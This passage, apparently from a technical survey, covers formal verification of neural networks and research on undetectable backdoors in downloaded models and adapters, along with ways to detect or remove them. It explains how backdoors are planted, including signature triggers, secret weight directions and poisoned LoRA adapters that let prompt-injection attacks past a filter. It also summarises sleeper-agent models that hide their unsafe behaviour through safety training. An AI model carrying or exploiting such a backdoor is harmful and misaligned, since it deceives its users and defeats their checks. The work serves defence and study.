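Another proposal is to verify a whole model block by block. The verifier would prove that if a block's inputs lie in one box, its outputs lie in another, and that each output box fits inside the next block's input box. The boxes would serve as specifications, like those for functions in ordinary code. So far the boxes do not fit together. For one layer of GPT-2, the input set used was about five times too small. Nobody would need to understand what a block does, but loose bounds at one block make the boxes larger for every later block.

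Proofs become easier where researchers do understand the structure. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used 102 proof strategies to prove lower limits on the accuracy of 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list. A better understanding of how the transformers worked led to shorter proofs and tighter limits. The main obstacle was small errors with no recognisable pattern that build up through the calculation.

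In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who works on AI safety, describes an automatic method that examines a trained network and writes a Python program that does the same job. In his example, the network had learned to add numbers, and his group proved that the extracted program adds any numbers correctly, not just those used in training. The customer could then run the program and discard the network. Both this method and the proofs by Gross and colleagues concern tasks that people already know how to program. They show that a network can contain structure a proof can use, but not that a network trained on general text has structure this simple.

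### Text as input

A verifier can check all the numbers in an interval at once, even though there are infinitely many, so the number of possible inputs is not itself an obstacle. Text is difficult because sentences with similar meanings do not form a simple set like an interval. "Send the file" and "don't send the file" share most of their words but have opposite meanings, while two good paraphrases may have no words in common.

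Verifiers can handle a fixed list of changes to a sentence. If each of ten words has five alternatives, there are $5^{10}$, almost ten million, versions of the sentence. Ladner and Althoff cover such combinations by drawing the smallest convex shape around the embeddings of each word's alternatives. The shape also includes points between the words, which don't correspond to any text, so a proof may fail because of an input that can never occur. The method doesn't cover paraphrases that change the sentence's structure.

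The contest also includes sentence classifiers, one of which is trained to recognise people asking whether they are talking to a machine. This matters because EU law requires chatbots to answer that question truthfully. The test's designers reworded each question in many ways, used a language model to turn each version into 30 numbers, and drew a box around the results. The verifier then checks that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. This is a proof about language, and a verified classifier could serve as a filter for a larger system. But the proof covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 weights. Nobody has proved that a new rewording will fall inside the box, because that depends on the much larger language model that produces the numbers.

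### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if computed from left to right and 1 if the subtraction is done first. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs. If a network's decision depends on such a difference, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the network in use.

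The contest's organisers faced this problem when deciding which counterexamples to accept. In earlier years they allowed small violations of the stated conditions, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a "counterexample" just outside the permitted region. In 2026, they required inputs to meet the conditions exactly and ran every counterexample with the same version of the same software. This makes the results reproducible, but as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, another implementation might still give a different answer in borderline cases.

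This obstacle is the easiest of the four to overcome. The French verifier PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, essentially by widening its bounds slightly. Some of the contest's networks for recognising traffic signs restrict most of their weights to +1 and −1, which avoids much of the rounding because sums of moderately sized whole numbers are exact. The only one that uses just these two weights was the least accurate, at 81.5% on German signs compared with over 95% for the other two, though it also worked with smaller images. A customer can also ask for a safety margin. If the proof shows that the right label always scores at least 0.1 higher than any other, rounding errors of 0.0001 cannot change the result. But the proof does not automatically apply if somebody later stores the weights with fewer digits, because that creates a different network.

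### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a programme called *guaranteed safe AI*. It would require a *world model*, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. Proof-carrying code already has all three, but its world model describes only a processor. The new programme would extend such models to physical and social consequences.

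Andrew Dickson objects to this extension in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he doubts that software could get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees. He adds that engineers have understood such limits for decades, and he is puzzled that leading advocates of verification mostly dismiss them.

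The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection about biology. The speaker likens the models that some proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that scientists do not know what much of human RNA does. The speaker supports using AI to write verified software but does not accept it as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself, partly because companies that limited themselves to verified tools would lose to competitors that built more general systems.

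In a reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who has written a research agenda for provably safe AI with Ben Goldhaber, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He accepts that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious obstacles. But he expects that within a decade adversaries will be much more powerful, which makes strong guarantees more necessary, and AI systems will be much better at mathematics, which should make proofs easier to produce. In his talk, Tegmark compares AI to medicines, which companies may not sell without quantitative evidence of safety, and argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal.

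Later events support Omohundro's prediction about proofs. In 2026, coding agents helped two researchers verify the kernel of xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. But easier proofs do not answer Dickson's objection, which concerns the world model. The contest includes a small example of this problem. In one set of problems, the task is to determine whether a neural network controller can keep a drone stable, with the drone represented by a second network trained to approximate how it moves. A verifier can prove that the controller stabilises this second network, but whether it stabilises a real drone depends on how good the approximation is, which engineers have to test by measurement.

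How hard it is for a customer to prove that a downloaded model follows a policy therefore depends largely on whether the policy's consequences take place inside the computer or in the outside world. As with agent skills, proving a limit on where the model may send messages requires verifying only the conventional software that enforces it. Proving that "the model never helps anyone make a dangerous virus" would require a model of biology and an exact definition of "help".

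## Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptographers have proved that some kinds of model can contain backdoors that no practical test can find. A customer who cannot prove that a downloaded model follows a policy therefore cannot always rely on testing it for a backdoor instead.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has held back and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The company can sell this service to applicants.

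### Black-box and white-box undetectability

The definition compares two suppliers. An honest supplier runs a known training algorithm and gets a model $h_n$. A dishonest one runs a different algorithm and gets a model $\tilde h_n$ and a key. Anyone with the key can flip the model's answer by changing the input slightly. The number $n$ is the *security parameter*. Raising it makes the secret harder to find, much as lengthening a password makes it harder to guess.

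A test $T$ is any procedure that examines a model and outputs 1 to flag it. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in polynomial time,

$$\big|\Pr[T(h_n)=1]-\Pr[T(\tilde h_n)=1]\big| \;\le\; n^{-\omega(1)}$$

Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. The bound on the right eventually falls below $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power of $1/n$, so for large $n$ the difference is too small to be useful.

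With *white-box undetectability*, this holds even if $T$ receives the complete model, including its weights. With *black-box undetectability*, it holds only if $T$ is limited to submitting inputs and seeing the outputs, like a customer of an online service.

A test that flags 2% of honest models therefore flags almost exactly 2% of backdoored ones. Measuring accuracy is also a polynomial-time test, so a backdoored model must be as accurate as an honest one.

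### A signature as the trigger

In a digital signature scheme, the owner of a secret key can sign any message and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can forge one in a practical amount of time. Goldwasser and colleagues describe adding a signature check to a model. If part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, the modified model gives whatever answer the signer chose. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer.

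This kind of backdoor is provably black-box undetectable for every training algorithm if *one-way functions* (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

A simplified version that replaces the signature with a hidden pattern of $n$ bits shows why trying inputs is hopeless. Any given input matches the pattern with probability $2^{-n}$. If $n$ is 100, a tester who had tried a billion inputs a second since the Big Bang would have had less than one chance in a thousand of finding a match.

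Anyone who can read the simplified model's weights can also read the pattern. If the backdoor uses signatures instead, the weights contain only the public key, so even a customer with all the weights cannot find an input on which the backdoored and original models disagree. Collecting other people's altered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones either, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call *non-replicability*.

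But the customer may notice that the model contains a signature check, which an ordinary loan model would not need. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the check for one suitable signature scheme fits into a network of only four layers, but they could not prove that a white-box inspector would miss it.

Fine-tuning is unlikely to remove this backdoor. It adjusts each weight according to how that weight affects the output on the training examples. In most natural versions of the construction, the weights of the signature check don't affect the output on examples without a valid signature, so fine-tuning leaves them unchanged while it updates the rest of the model.

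### A secret in the random weights

To get white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to much simpler networks. *Random Fourier Features* is a training method from 2007 for networks with one hidden layer. The network classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

The numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the $w_i$. A dishonest supplier can follow the algorithm on the correct data and tamper only with the $g_i$, drawing them from a distribution that looks like the usual bell curve but hides a secret direction. Adding this secret to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since $\cos(t+\pi) = -\cos t$, every term changes sign, and so does the decision.

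Detecting the tampering would require solving a *lattice problem*. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the task is, roughly, to find the shortest steps between its points. Nobody knows a fast way to do this, even with a quantum computer, and much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on such problems being hard.

A similar construction works for a single layer of random ReLU units. It relies on the *planted clique* problem. Suppose we toss a coin for each pair among a million people to decide whether they know each other, then pick 100 people and introduce them all to one another. A group of mutual acquaintances that large would almost never arise by chance, yet nobody knows a fast way to detect it.

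The cosine backdoor has two weaknesses. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one version from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that someone without the key can efficiently find changes that work even better. The key therefore gives the supplier no real advantage, and the customer should worry more about the network's general fragility.

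### The effect on robustness certificates

Suppose a training algorithm produced perfectly robust classifiers, meaning that no small change to any input altered the label. If a supplier could plant a white-box undetectable backdoor relative to that algorithm, the supplier could produce classifiers in which every input had a small change that flipped its label, and no efficient test could distinguish them from the robust ones.

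An efficient, sound verifier must reject the backdoored classifiers. It must then also reject the honest ones almost every time, because otherwise its verdicts could be used to tell the two apart.

If a tool such as α,β-CROWN is sound, its proof about a particular network and input holds no matter who trained the network, so the certificates it has already produced remain valid. But the verifier loses completeness. For the networks that the theorem covers, an efficient sound verifier can hardly ever certify robustness to changes as large as the backdoor's, even when the supplier was honest. It may still be able to certify robustness to smaller changes.

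Training for robustness does not prevent this backdoor. The cosine construction works with any method of setting the $w_i$, including methods that produce certifiably robust linear models, because the secret is in the layer before them.

### Deeper networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers networks of any depth, but assumes that even honest suppliers *obfuscate* their models before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still computes the same outputs but nobody can understand how. A supplier might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. The paper uses *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart. If indistinguishability obfuscation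 and one-way functions exist, a supplier can hide a white-box undetectable, non-replicable backdoor in any network obfuscated this way.

Kalavasis and colleagues extend the result to language models. A trigger for a loan model can hide in the last digits of a number, but text has no such digits, so they also assume a *steganographic function*, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues agree that this kind of obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use. Even if it became practical, a customer could refuse to accept obfuscated models.

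*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. The attack hides a secret signal in the fully connected layers near the output and masks it with random noise. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable assumes that *sparse PCA* is hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can detect slight extra variation in random data along a hidden direction involving only a few coordinates. Researchers base this assumption on the planted clique problem.

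They tested the attack on three network designs and three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label at least 93.5% of the time with every design, and 99.6% with a vision transformer. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 means random guessing. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor only in some cases.

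The proof uses a more favourable comparison than the 2022 definition. A pre-trained classifier has one fixed set of weights, so there is no honest distribution to compare it with. Choudhary and colleagues instead compare the backdoored classifier with a copy of the original that has only the noise added. They argue that this is enough, because a good detector should not reject a harmless model for being noisy. But the theorem does not rule out a test that rejects every model that seems to contain such noise, and a customer could use that test and lose very little if honest suppliers do not add the noise.

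The attack also reduced accuracy on ordinary images by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with the proof, since measuring accuracy is an efficient test. If the noisy copy keeps its accuracy, a loss of several points distinguishes the backdoored version from the copy. If the copy loses just as much, it does not meet the proof's requirement that it be equivalent to the original. The theorem describes what happens as networks grow, and the networks in the experiment may be too small for it to apply closely.

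### When unlimited computing power does not help

The results so far leave open that a tester with enough computing power could find the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues close off this possibility for certain deep networks. They measure the difference between honest and backdoored models by *total variation distance*, which is the largest gap in how often any test, however slow, could flag the two kinds. If the first layer turns $n$ input numbers into $m$ numbers, then the distance is about

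$$\sqrt{m/n}$$

up to logarithmic factors. If $n$ is 10,000 times as large as $m$, this is 0.01. Ignoring those factors, even an all-powerful observer would then flag backdoored models at most one percentage point more often than honest ones.

The theorem applies only if the network meets three conditions:

- The first layer consists of random weights that training never changes, and it outputs fewer numbers than it receives.
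- The remaining layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink the differences between inputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the colour values of an image.

This backdoor lets the supplier make a large change to any input with almost no effect on the output, instead of flipping labels. The change serves as the key. In one experiment, the network placed an altered picture of an ankle boot much closer to the original than to a random picture of another boot. An attacker could use this against a system that has to tell inputs apart, for example by creating false matches.

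Honest networks of this type also have such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently if certain lattice problems are hard. A dishonest supplier differs mainly in knowing some of these pairs. An observer with unlimited computing power could find pairs in both kinds of network, and so would learn almost nothing about whether the supplier was honest. The assumption about lattice problems is needed only to show that other people can't find such pairs efficiently. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use, in which a supplier reveals the secret to prove that it trained the model.

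### "The buyer can never be sure"

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier has to accept the risk of a backdoor. Their reasoning depends on four premises:

1. The supplier controls the training, or at least its random numbers.
2. The buyer's tests have to finish in a practical amount of time.
3. The cryptographic assumptions are true.
4. One of the constructions fits the model that the buyer received.

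If all four hold, a dishonest supplier can deliver a backdoored model that no test available to the buyer will expose.

The first premise is true of most downloaded models, but not of a well-known model that a stranger has altered and uploaded again, because the buyer can compare it with the original.

The second is hard to dispute, and the result of Bogdanov and colleagues does not need it. But statements about polynomial time describe what happens as $n$ grows, so they don't establish how many years a test would take on a particular network. Designers of encryption systems choose key lengths by estimating how much computation the best known attacks need, and somebody would have to make a similar estimate for each of these backdoors.

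The third premise is safer for some constructions than for others. If one-way functions did not exist, forgers could break every digital signature scheme, including those that protect software updates, so few buyers would want to assume they don't exist. Cryptographers have also studied lattice problems intensively. Planted clique is widely believed to be hard, but less everyday security depends on it.

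The fourth premise is the weakest, because each construction covers only some models or some testers:

| Result | Models covered | What the tester may see | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Answers only | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random weights | One hidden layer of random cosine or ReLU units | All weights | Lattice problems or planted clique |
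| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks; language models if a steganographic function exists | All weights | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers, compared with noisy copies | All weights | Sparse PCA |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep feedforward networks with a random first layer | All weights | None |

Today's language models are deep transformers whose developers train all the layers and do not obfuscate the trained model in this sense. None of the white-box results in the table covers such a model with downloadable weights.

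The signature result comes closer for a model that customers can reach only through an online service. Its theorem covers classifiers and numerical predictions, but a supplier could run a signature check alongside a language model in much the same way. The user's text would have to contain the signature, either as a strange string of characters or hidden by steganography.

Even when all four premises hold, the argument shows only that some backdoors escape every efficient test. Many attackers plant backdoors by *poisoning*, or adding misleading examples to the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues think this probably leaves detectable traces, so a test can still be useful against these attackers. A buyer may also be able to make a model safe without learning whether it had a backdoor.

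### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, compares this approach to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves theorems based on this idea, using a 1980s method for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits), but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 7 + 5, a user can pick a random number, such as 31, and ask the program for three results:

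1. 7 + 31, which is 38.
2. 5 − 31, which is 74 modulo 100.
3. 38 + 74, which is 12 modulo 100.

Each answer is wrong with probability 15%, so all three are right at least 55% of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost certainly correct. This works even if the program gets 7 + 5 wrong, because the user never runs it on that input.

The same idea works for a model if the true answers are close to a linear function of the inputs. Suppose a model estimates house prices from $n$ features, and the supplier has corrupted its estimate for one house. The customer draws a line through that house in the space of possible inputs and picks two random points on it, so that each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in that space. An accuracy test would have revealed corruption at many inputs, so the model's estimates at both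 points are probably good. If they are 310 at a distance of 2 from the house and 330 at a distance of 6, the price rises by 5 per unit of distance, and the house should cost 300. The customer repeats this several times and takes the median.

This is why the method works where randomised smoothing can fail. Smoothing runs the model on inputs close to the one of interest, and the supplier can corrupt the model's outputs on all of them without noticeably reducing overall accuracy.

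The customer gets nearly the same answer whatever the supplier did to the model. That answer may still be wrong, but the supplier has almost no influence over how it is wrong. For some yes-or-no tasks, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve, Goldwasser and colleagues can produce an entire clean model more efficiently than any known method can train one from scratch.

The main drawback is that small errors grow. The random points tend to lie far from the house, so a slight error in their prices becomes a large error in the price the line gives for the house. In the basic theorem, errors can grow by a factor of $20n$, where $n$ is the number of features. With 1,000 features, the model's estimates must be within 1/20,000 of a unit on most inputs to guarantee a final error of at most one unit. If the true function is a polynomial of degree $d$, the factor is on the order of $(nd^2)^d$,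 which is 16 million for 1,000 features and degree 2.

The customer also has to know that the task has the right structure, because the theorems assume that the true answers are nearly linear, nearly polynomial or similarly simple, and that inputs are spread evenly over a known region. The customer can check anything the theorems assume about the model. Nobody knows how to work out the right answer to one prompt from a language model's answers to other random prompts, so the method does not apply to today's language models. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the method might one day work for practical models.

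### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender can recognise the trigger when somebody uses it. They define this as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses how likely each input is, and an honest function $f$ from some class.
2. Chance picks an input $x^*$ to be the trigger.
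3. The attacker chooses a function $f^*$ from the same class that gives a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input, or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to say which.

The defender may examine the whole function. If the defender has unlimited computing power, its probability of losing is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$ times the *VC dimension* of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. With a VC dimension of one million and a backdoor that affects one input in a billion, the product is 0.001.

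A backdoor is easier to catch when it affects fewer inputs. The defender takes a small random sample of the function's answers, learns from it what the answer to the current input should be, and compares that with the function's actual answer. The defender repeats the process with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the backdoor corrupts very few answers, a sample is unlikely to include any of them.

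When computing power is realistically limited, whether a defence exists depends on the class of functions. If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in a class from examples, that class has an efficient defence. For decision trees of reasonable size, with all inputs equally likely, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But for the class of all circuits of polynomial size, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, including indistinguishability obfuscation. A neural network can imitate any such circuit, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence can work for all networks. We don't yet know whether one could work for the networks that ordinary training produces, such as language models.

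Christiano and colleagues' most questionable assumption is that the trigger is chosen at random. They need it because an attacker who could choose the trigger freely would find it too easy to hide a backdoor. The supplier of a downloaded model can usually choose the trigger, and can pick a phrase that no customer would type by accident. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) assume nearly the opposite: the attacker may choose which input to corrupt but cannot influence the task. In addition, the defence of Christiano and colleagues examines inputs as they arrive, so it is a form of runtime monitoring that a customer cannot complete before deployment.

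### Checking the training instead of the weights

A supplier could instead prove that it trained the model as agreed. Cryptographic methods let one computer prove to another that it ran a particular program on particular data, and checking the proof takes much less work than running the program. As with proof-carrying code, the buyer would not have to trust the supplier.

The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues identifies a gap in this defence. In their random-weight constructions, the supplier runs the right algorithm on the right data and cheats only when it draws the random numbers. The same is true of the 2026 construction by Bogdanov and colleagues. A proof of correct training therefore has to cover the random numbers as well. The 2022 paper suggests three ways to do this:

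- The buyer supplies the random numbers.
- The supplier proves that it drew them correctly.
- Several servers generate them jointly, using a protocol whose results are random as long as at least one server is honest.

Producing the proof takes much more computation than the training itself. Training a large language model may already occupy thousands of processors for months, so adding the proof would be a heavy burden.

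More seriously, the method suits only a buyer who knows exactly what training it wants and is paying someone else for the computing power. Most customers also rely on the supplier's expertise, so the supplier chooses the algorithm and the data. A dishonest supplier could poison the data, train on them exactly as declared, and give a valid proof of having done so. Goldwasser and colleagues left this case to future work. It is the usual case for language models, because people who download a finished model had no say in its training. Even with a complete proof of training, they would have to judge whether the data were safe to train on.

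## Tests for backdoors in downloaded models and adapters

The proofs that some backdoors escape every efficient white-box test do not apply to today's downloadable language models, so it is worth testing these models for the traces a backdoor may leave. Researchers look for these traces in the model's weights, its answers, or its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input.

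### Twenty numbers from an adapter

An adapter is convenient to test because it contains only what its supplier changed. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that never runs the model. It uses the fact that any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each turning one input direction into one output direction. The strengths of these patterns are the matrix's *singular values*. A backdoor links a trigger to a response, so the researchers expected it to appear as one unusually strong pattern.

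The detector works as follows:

1. Multiply the adapter's two thin matrices to get the change $\Delta W = BA$ that it makes to each of four matrices in one attention layer. These matrices produce the queries, the keys, the information that attention averages, and the layer's output.
2. For each change, compute the largest singular value $\sigma_1$, the overall size (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), and three measures of concentration. The first is $E = \sigma_1 / \sum_j \sigma_j$, the strongest pattern's share of the total. Another is the entropy $H = -\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j$, where $\pi_j$ is the share of pattern $j$. The last is the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.
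3. Combine the resulting 20 numbers into a score between 0 and 1, using a formula fitted to adapters already known to be harmless or backdoored.
4. Flag the adapter if the score reaches a threshold.

If a change has four patterns of equal strength, $E$ is 0.25 and $H$ is 1.39. If the strengths are 7, 1, 1 and 1, $E$ rises to 0.7 and $H$ falls to 0.94.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each model, they fitted the detector to 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new ones of each kind. It classified all 300 test adapters correctly. The backdoor trigger was either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and poisoned examples made up between 1% and 5% of the training data. In the Llama adapters with 5% poisoning, the strongest pattern often corresponded directly to words like "HACKED",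 the response the attacker wanted, but with 1% poisoning it usually didn't.

However, the test adapters had the same two triggers as those used to fit the detector, and their harmless tasks came from the same datasets. The perfect score therefore shows that the detector can identify new adapters containing the attacks it was fitted on. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the detector, but note that they might spread the malicious change over more patterns or more matrices.

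### Trying possible triggers

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, compares a test of an adapter's weights with a test of its answers. Most of the adapters turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion weights, into a filter that labels prompts as injection attacks or harmless. To plant a backdoor, Lelle put "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to a numbered internet standards document, in front of attack prompts and labelled them harmless. Adding 25 such examples to 546 ordinary ones was enough to make the filter miss every attack in the test set when the phrase was present. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7%, the same as without the poisoned examples.

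The test of answers has four steps:

1. Collect prompts that the filter should label as attacks, and a list of 21 possible triggers. Lelle's list included RFC citations, references to other technical standards, random rare phrases and claims of authority.
2. Put each possible trigger $p$ in front of every attack prompt, and record the share $r_p$ that the filter now labels harmless.
3. Compute the mean of the $r_p$ and the gap between the highest $r_p$ and that mean.
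4. Flag the adapter if these figures exceed the highest values found in clean adapters.

For the adapter with 25 poisoned examples, the highest share was 1.00 and the mean was 0.30, so the gap was 0.70. For a clean adapter, the gap was 0.02. The test requires knowing which wrong answer the attacker wants, which is obvious for a filter with two possible answers but much less so for a general assistant.

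Lelle tried the test on four clean adapters and 30 poisoned ones, and it separated them perfectly. It still did so when the list left out the exact trigger, because the backdoor responded to almost any RFC citation. When the list had no RFC citations, the test missed five of the 30 poisoned adapters, all of which had weak backdoors that often failed.

Inputs other than the planted trigger can also set off a backdoor, and they are hard to predict. When Lelle trained Llama 3.2 1B on the same data, the model responded to "per", the beginning of the phrase, instead of "RFC". The nonsense prefix "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" then got at least 85% of attacks past the two filters with strong backdoors. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also describes backdoors that respond to words other than the planted trigger. This helps the customer, who may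 only need to guess something close to the trigger.

But Lelle also trained Qwen adapters with the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X", and these responded only to close variants of it. Without those variants on the list, three backdoored adapters had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, while a clean one had 0.029. The mean worked slightly better, flagging two of the three backdoored adapters, and the third was right at the threshold.

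The thresholds are uncertain too, because Lelle set them just high enough that none of four clean adapters was flagged. A fifth clean adapter from the same process would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than the other four. The false positive rate could therefore be high enough to be a serious nuisance in practice, even though this experiment had no false positives.

### Why the two weight tests disagree

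Lelle's weight test computes the size of the adapter's change to each of 196 matrices, adjusts for the matrices' dimensions, and measures how much these sizes vary. The table reports the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Base model | Clean and backdoored adapters | AUC, variation in size | AUC, average size |
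|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 and 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 and 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

On the larger Qwen model, the random numbers that training started from affected the sizes more than the poisoning did. The threshold also depended on the adapter's rank, which is the number of columns in $B$. The threshold for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. A customer can read the rank from the adapter's settings file, but must find a new threshold for each rank and base model. The thresholds for the test of answers worked unchanged on the other two models, although Lelle checked this with only one clean adapter for each.

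The February and May studies both found that poisoning can leave measurable traces in an adapter's weights, and that the most useful measurement varies between base models. Their results differ on what the traces look like. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that measures of concentration were the most informative and overall size the least. In Lelle's main experiment, size worked best and several measures of concentration performed close to chance, so Lelle rejected the idea that a backdoor appears as one strong pattern. That rejection seems too firm, because one of Lelle's entropy measures reached an AUC of 0.917 in the direction the idea predicts.

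The difference probably comes from the adapters each study tested. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used adapters that changed only the attention matrices in one layer. Lelle's changed every layer, including the *MLP blocks*, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately after attention has combined them. To locate the backdoor, Lelle ran a poisoned adapter while replacing some of its activations with those of a clean one, four layers at a time. Replacing the output of the MLP blocks cut the attack's success rate from 73% to as little as 3%, while replacing the information that attention averages never brought it below 47%. Much of this backdoor was therefore in the MLP blocks, which the 20 numbers do not describe.

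The choice of harmless adapters also matters. Those in the February study came from eight datasets, which probably made their sizes vary for reasons unrelated to backdoors. Lelle's clean and poisoned adapters had the same task, so a small difference in size stood out. Neither study ran the other's detector on its own adapters, a test that would show how much each of these differences matters.

### Whole models

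A customer who downloads a complete model may have no clean original to subtract from it, and the backdoor can be anywhere in the model. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI on this problem from 2020. Teams built detectors, and government laboratories tested them on models the teams had not seen.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that analysing weights is fast and works best on small models, when the tester has similar models for comparison. In large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint, as in Lelle's experiment with Qwen 7B. *Trigger inversion*, which searches for an input that makes the model misbehave, needs far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the programme's models grew. Methods that worked for images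 often failed for text. Reese and colleagues describe detecting backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible texts to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

The programme also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model develops by itself when it learns a misleading shortcut. For example, if every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, the model may rely on the grass to recognise cows. An attacker can exploit such a weakness like a planted backdoor. Finding a trigger is therefore good evidence that the model is unsafe, but not that its supplier is dishonest.

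In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models, including one that made a model write insecure code when the prompt stated a particular year. The backdoors remained after standard safety training, and training against the bad behaviour could teach a model to hide it better.

Several later detectors target models of this type. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner developed at Microsoft, which relies on the tendency of such models to memorise the poisoned examples. It has three stages:

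1. Get the model to repeat text that it memorised during training.
2. Look for pieces of text that keep recurring in the results.
3. Put each piece into prompts, and rank the pieces by how much the model's predictions and attention then resemble those typical of a triggered backdoor.

The scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it reconstructed a working trigger for the insecure-code backdoor in most of six models. It suits fixed triggers and has little to analyse if the model hasn't memorised the examples.

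Many triggers are not fixed pieces of text. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions earlier attacks in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. When fine-tuning is the trigger, a string search would have no text to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as the prompt implying that the year is 2028. They assumed that the tester already knew the bad behaviour, which most customers would not. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

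### Comparing activations

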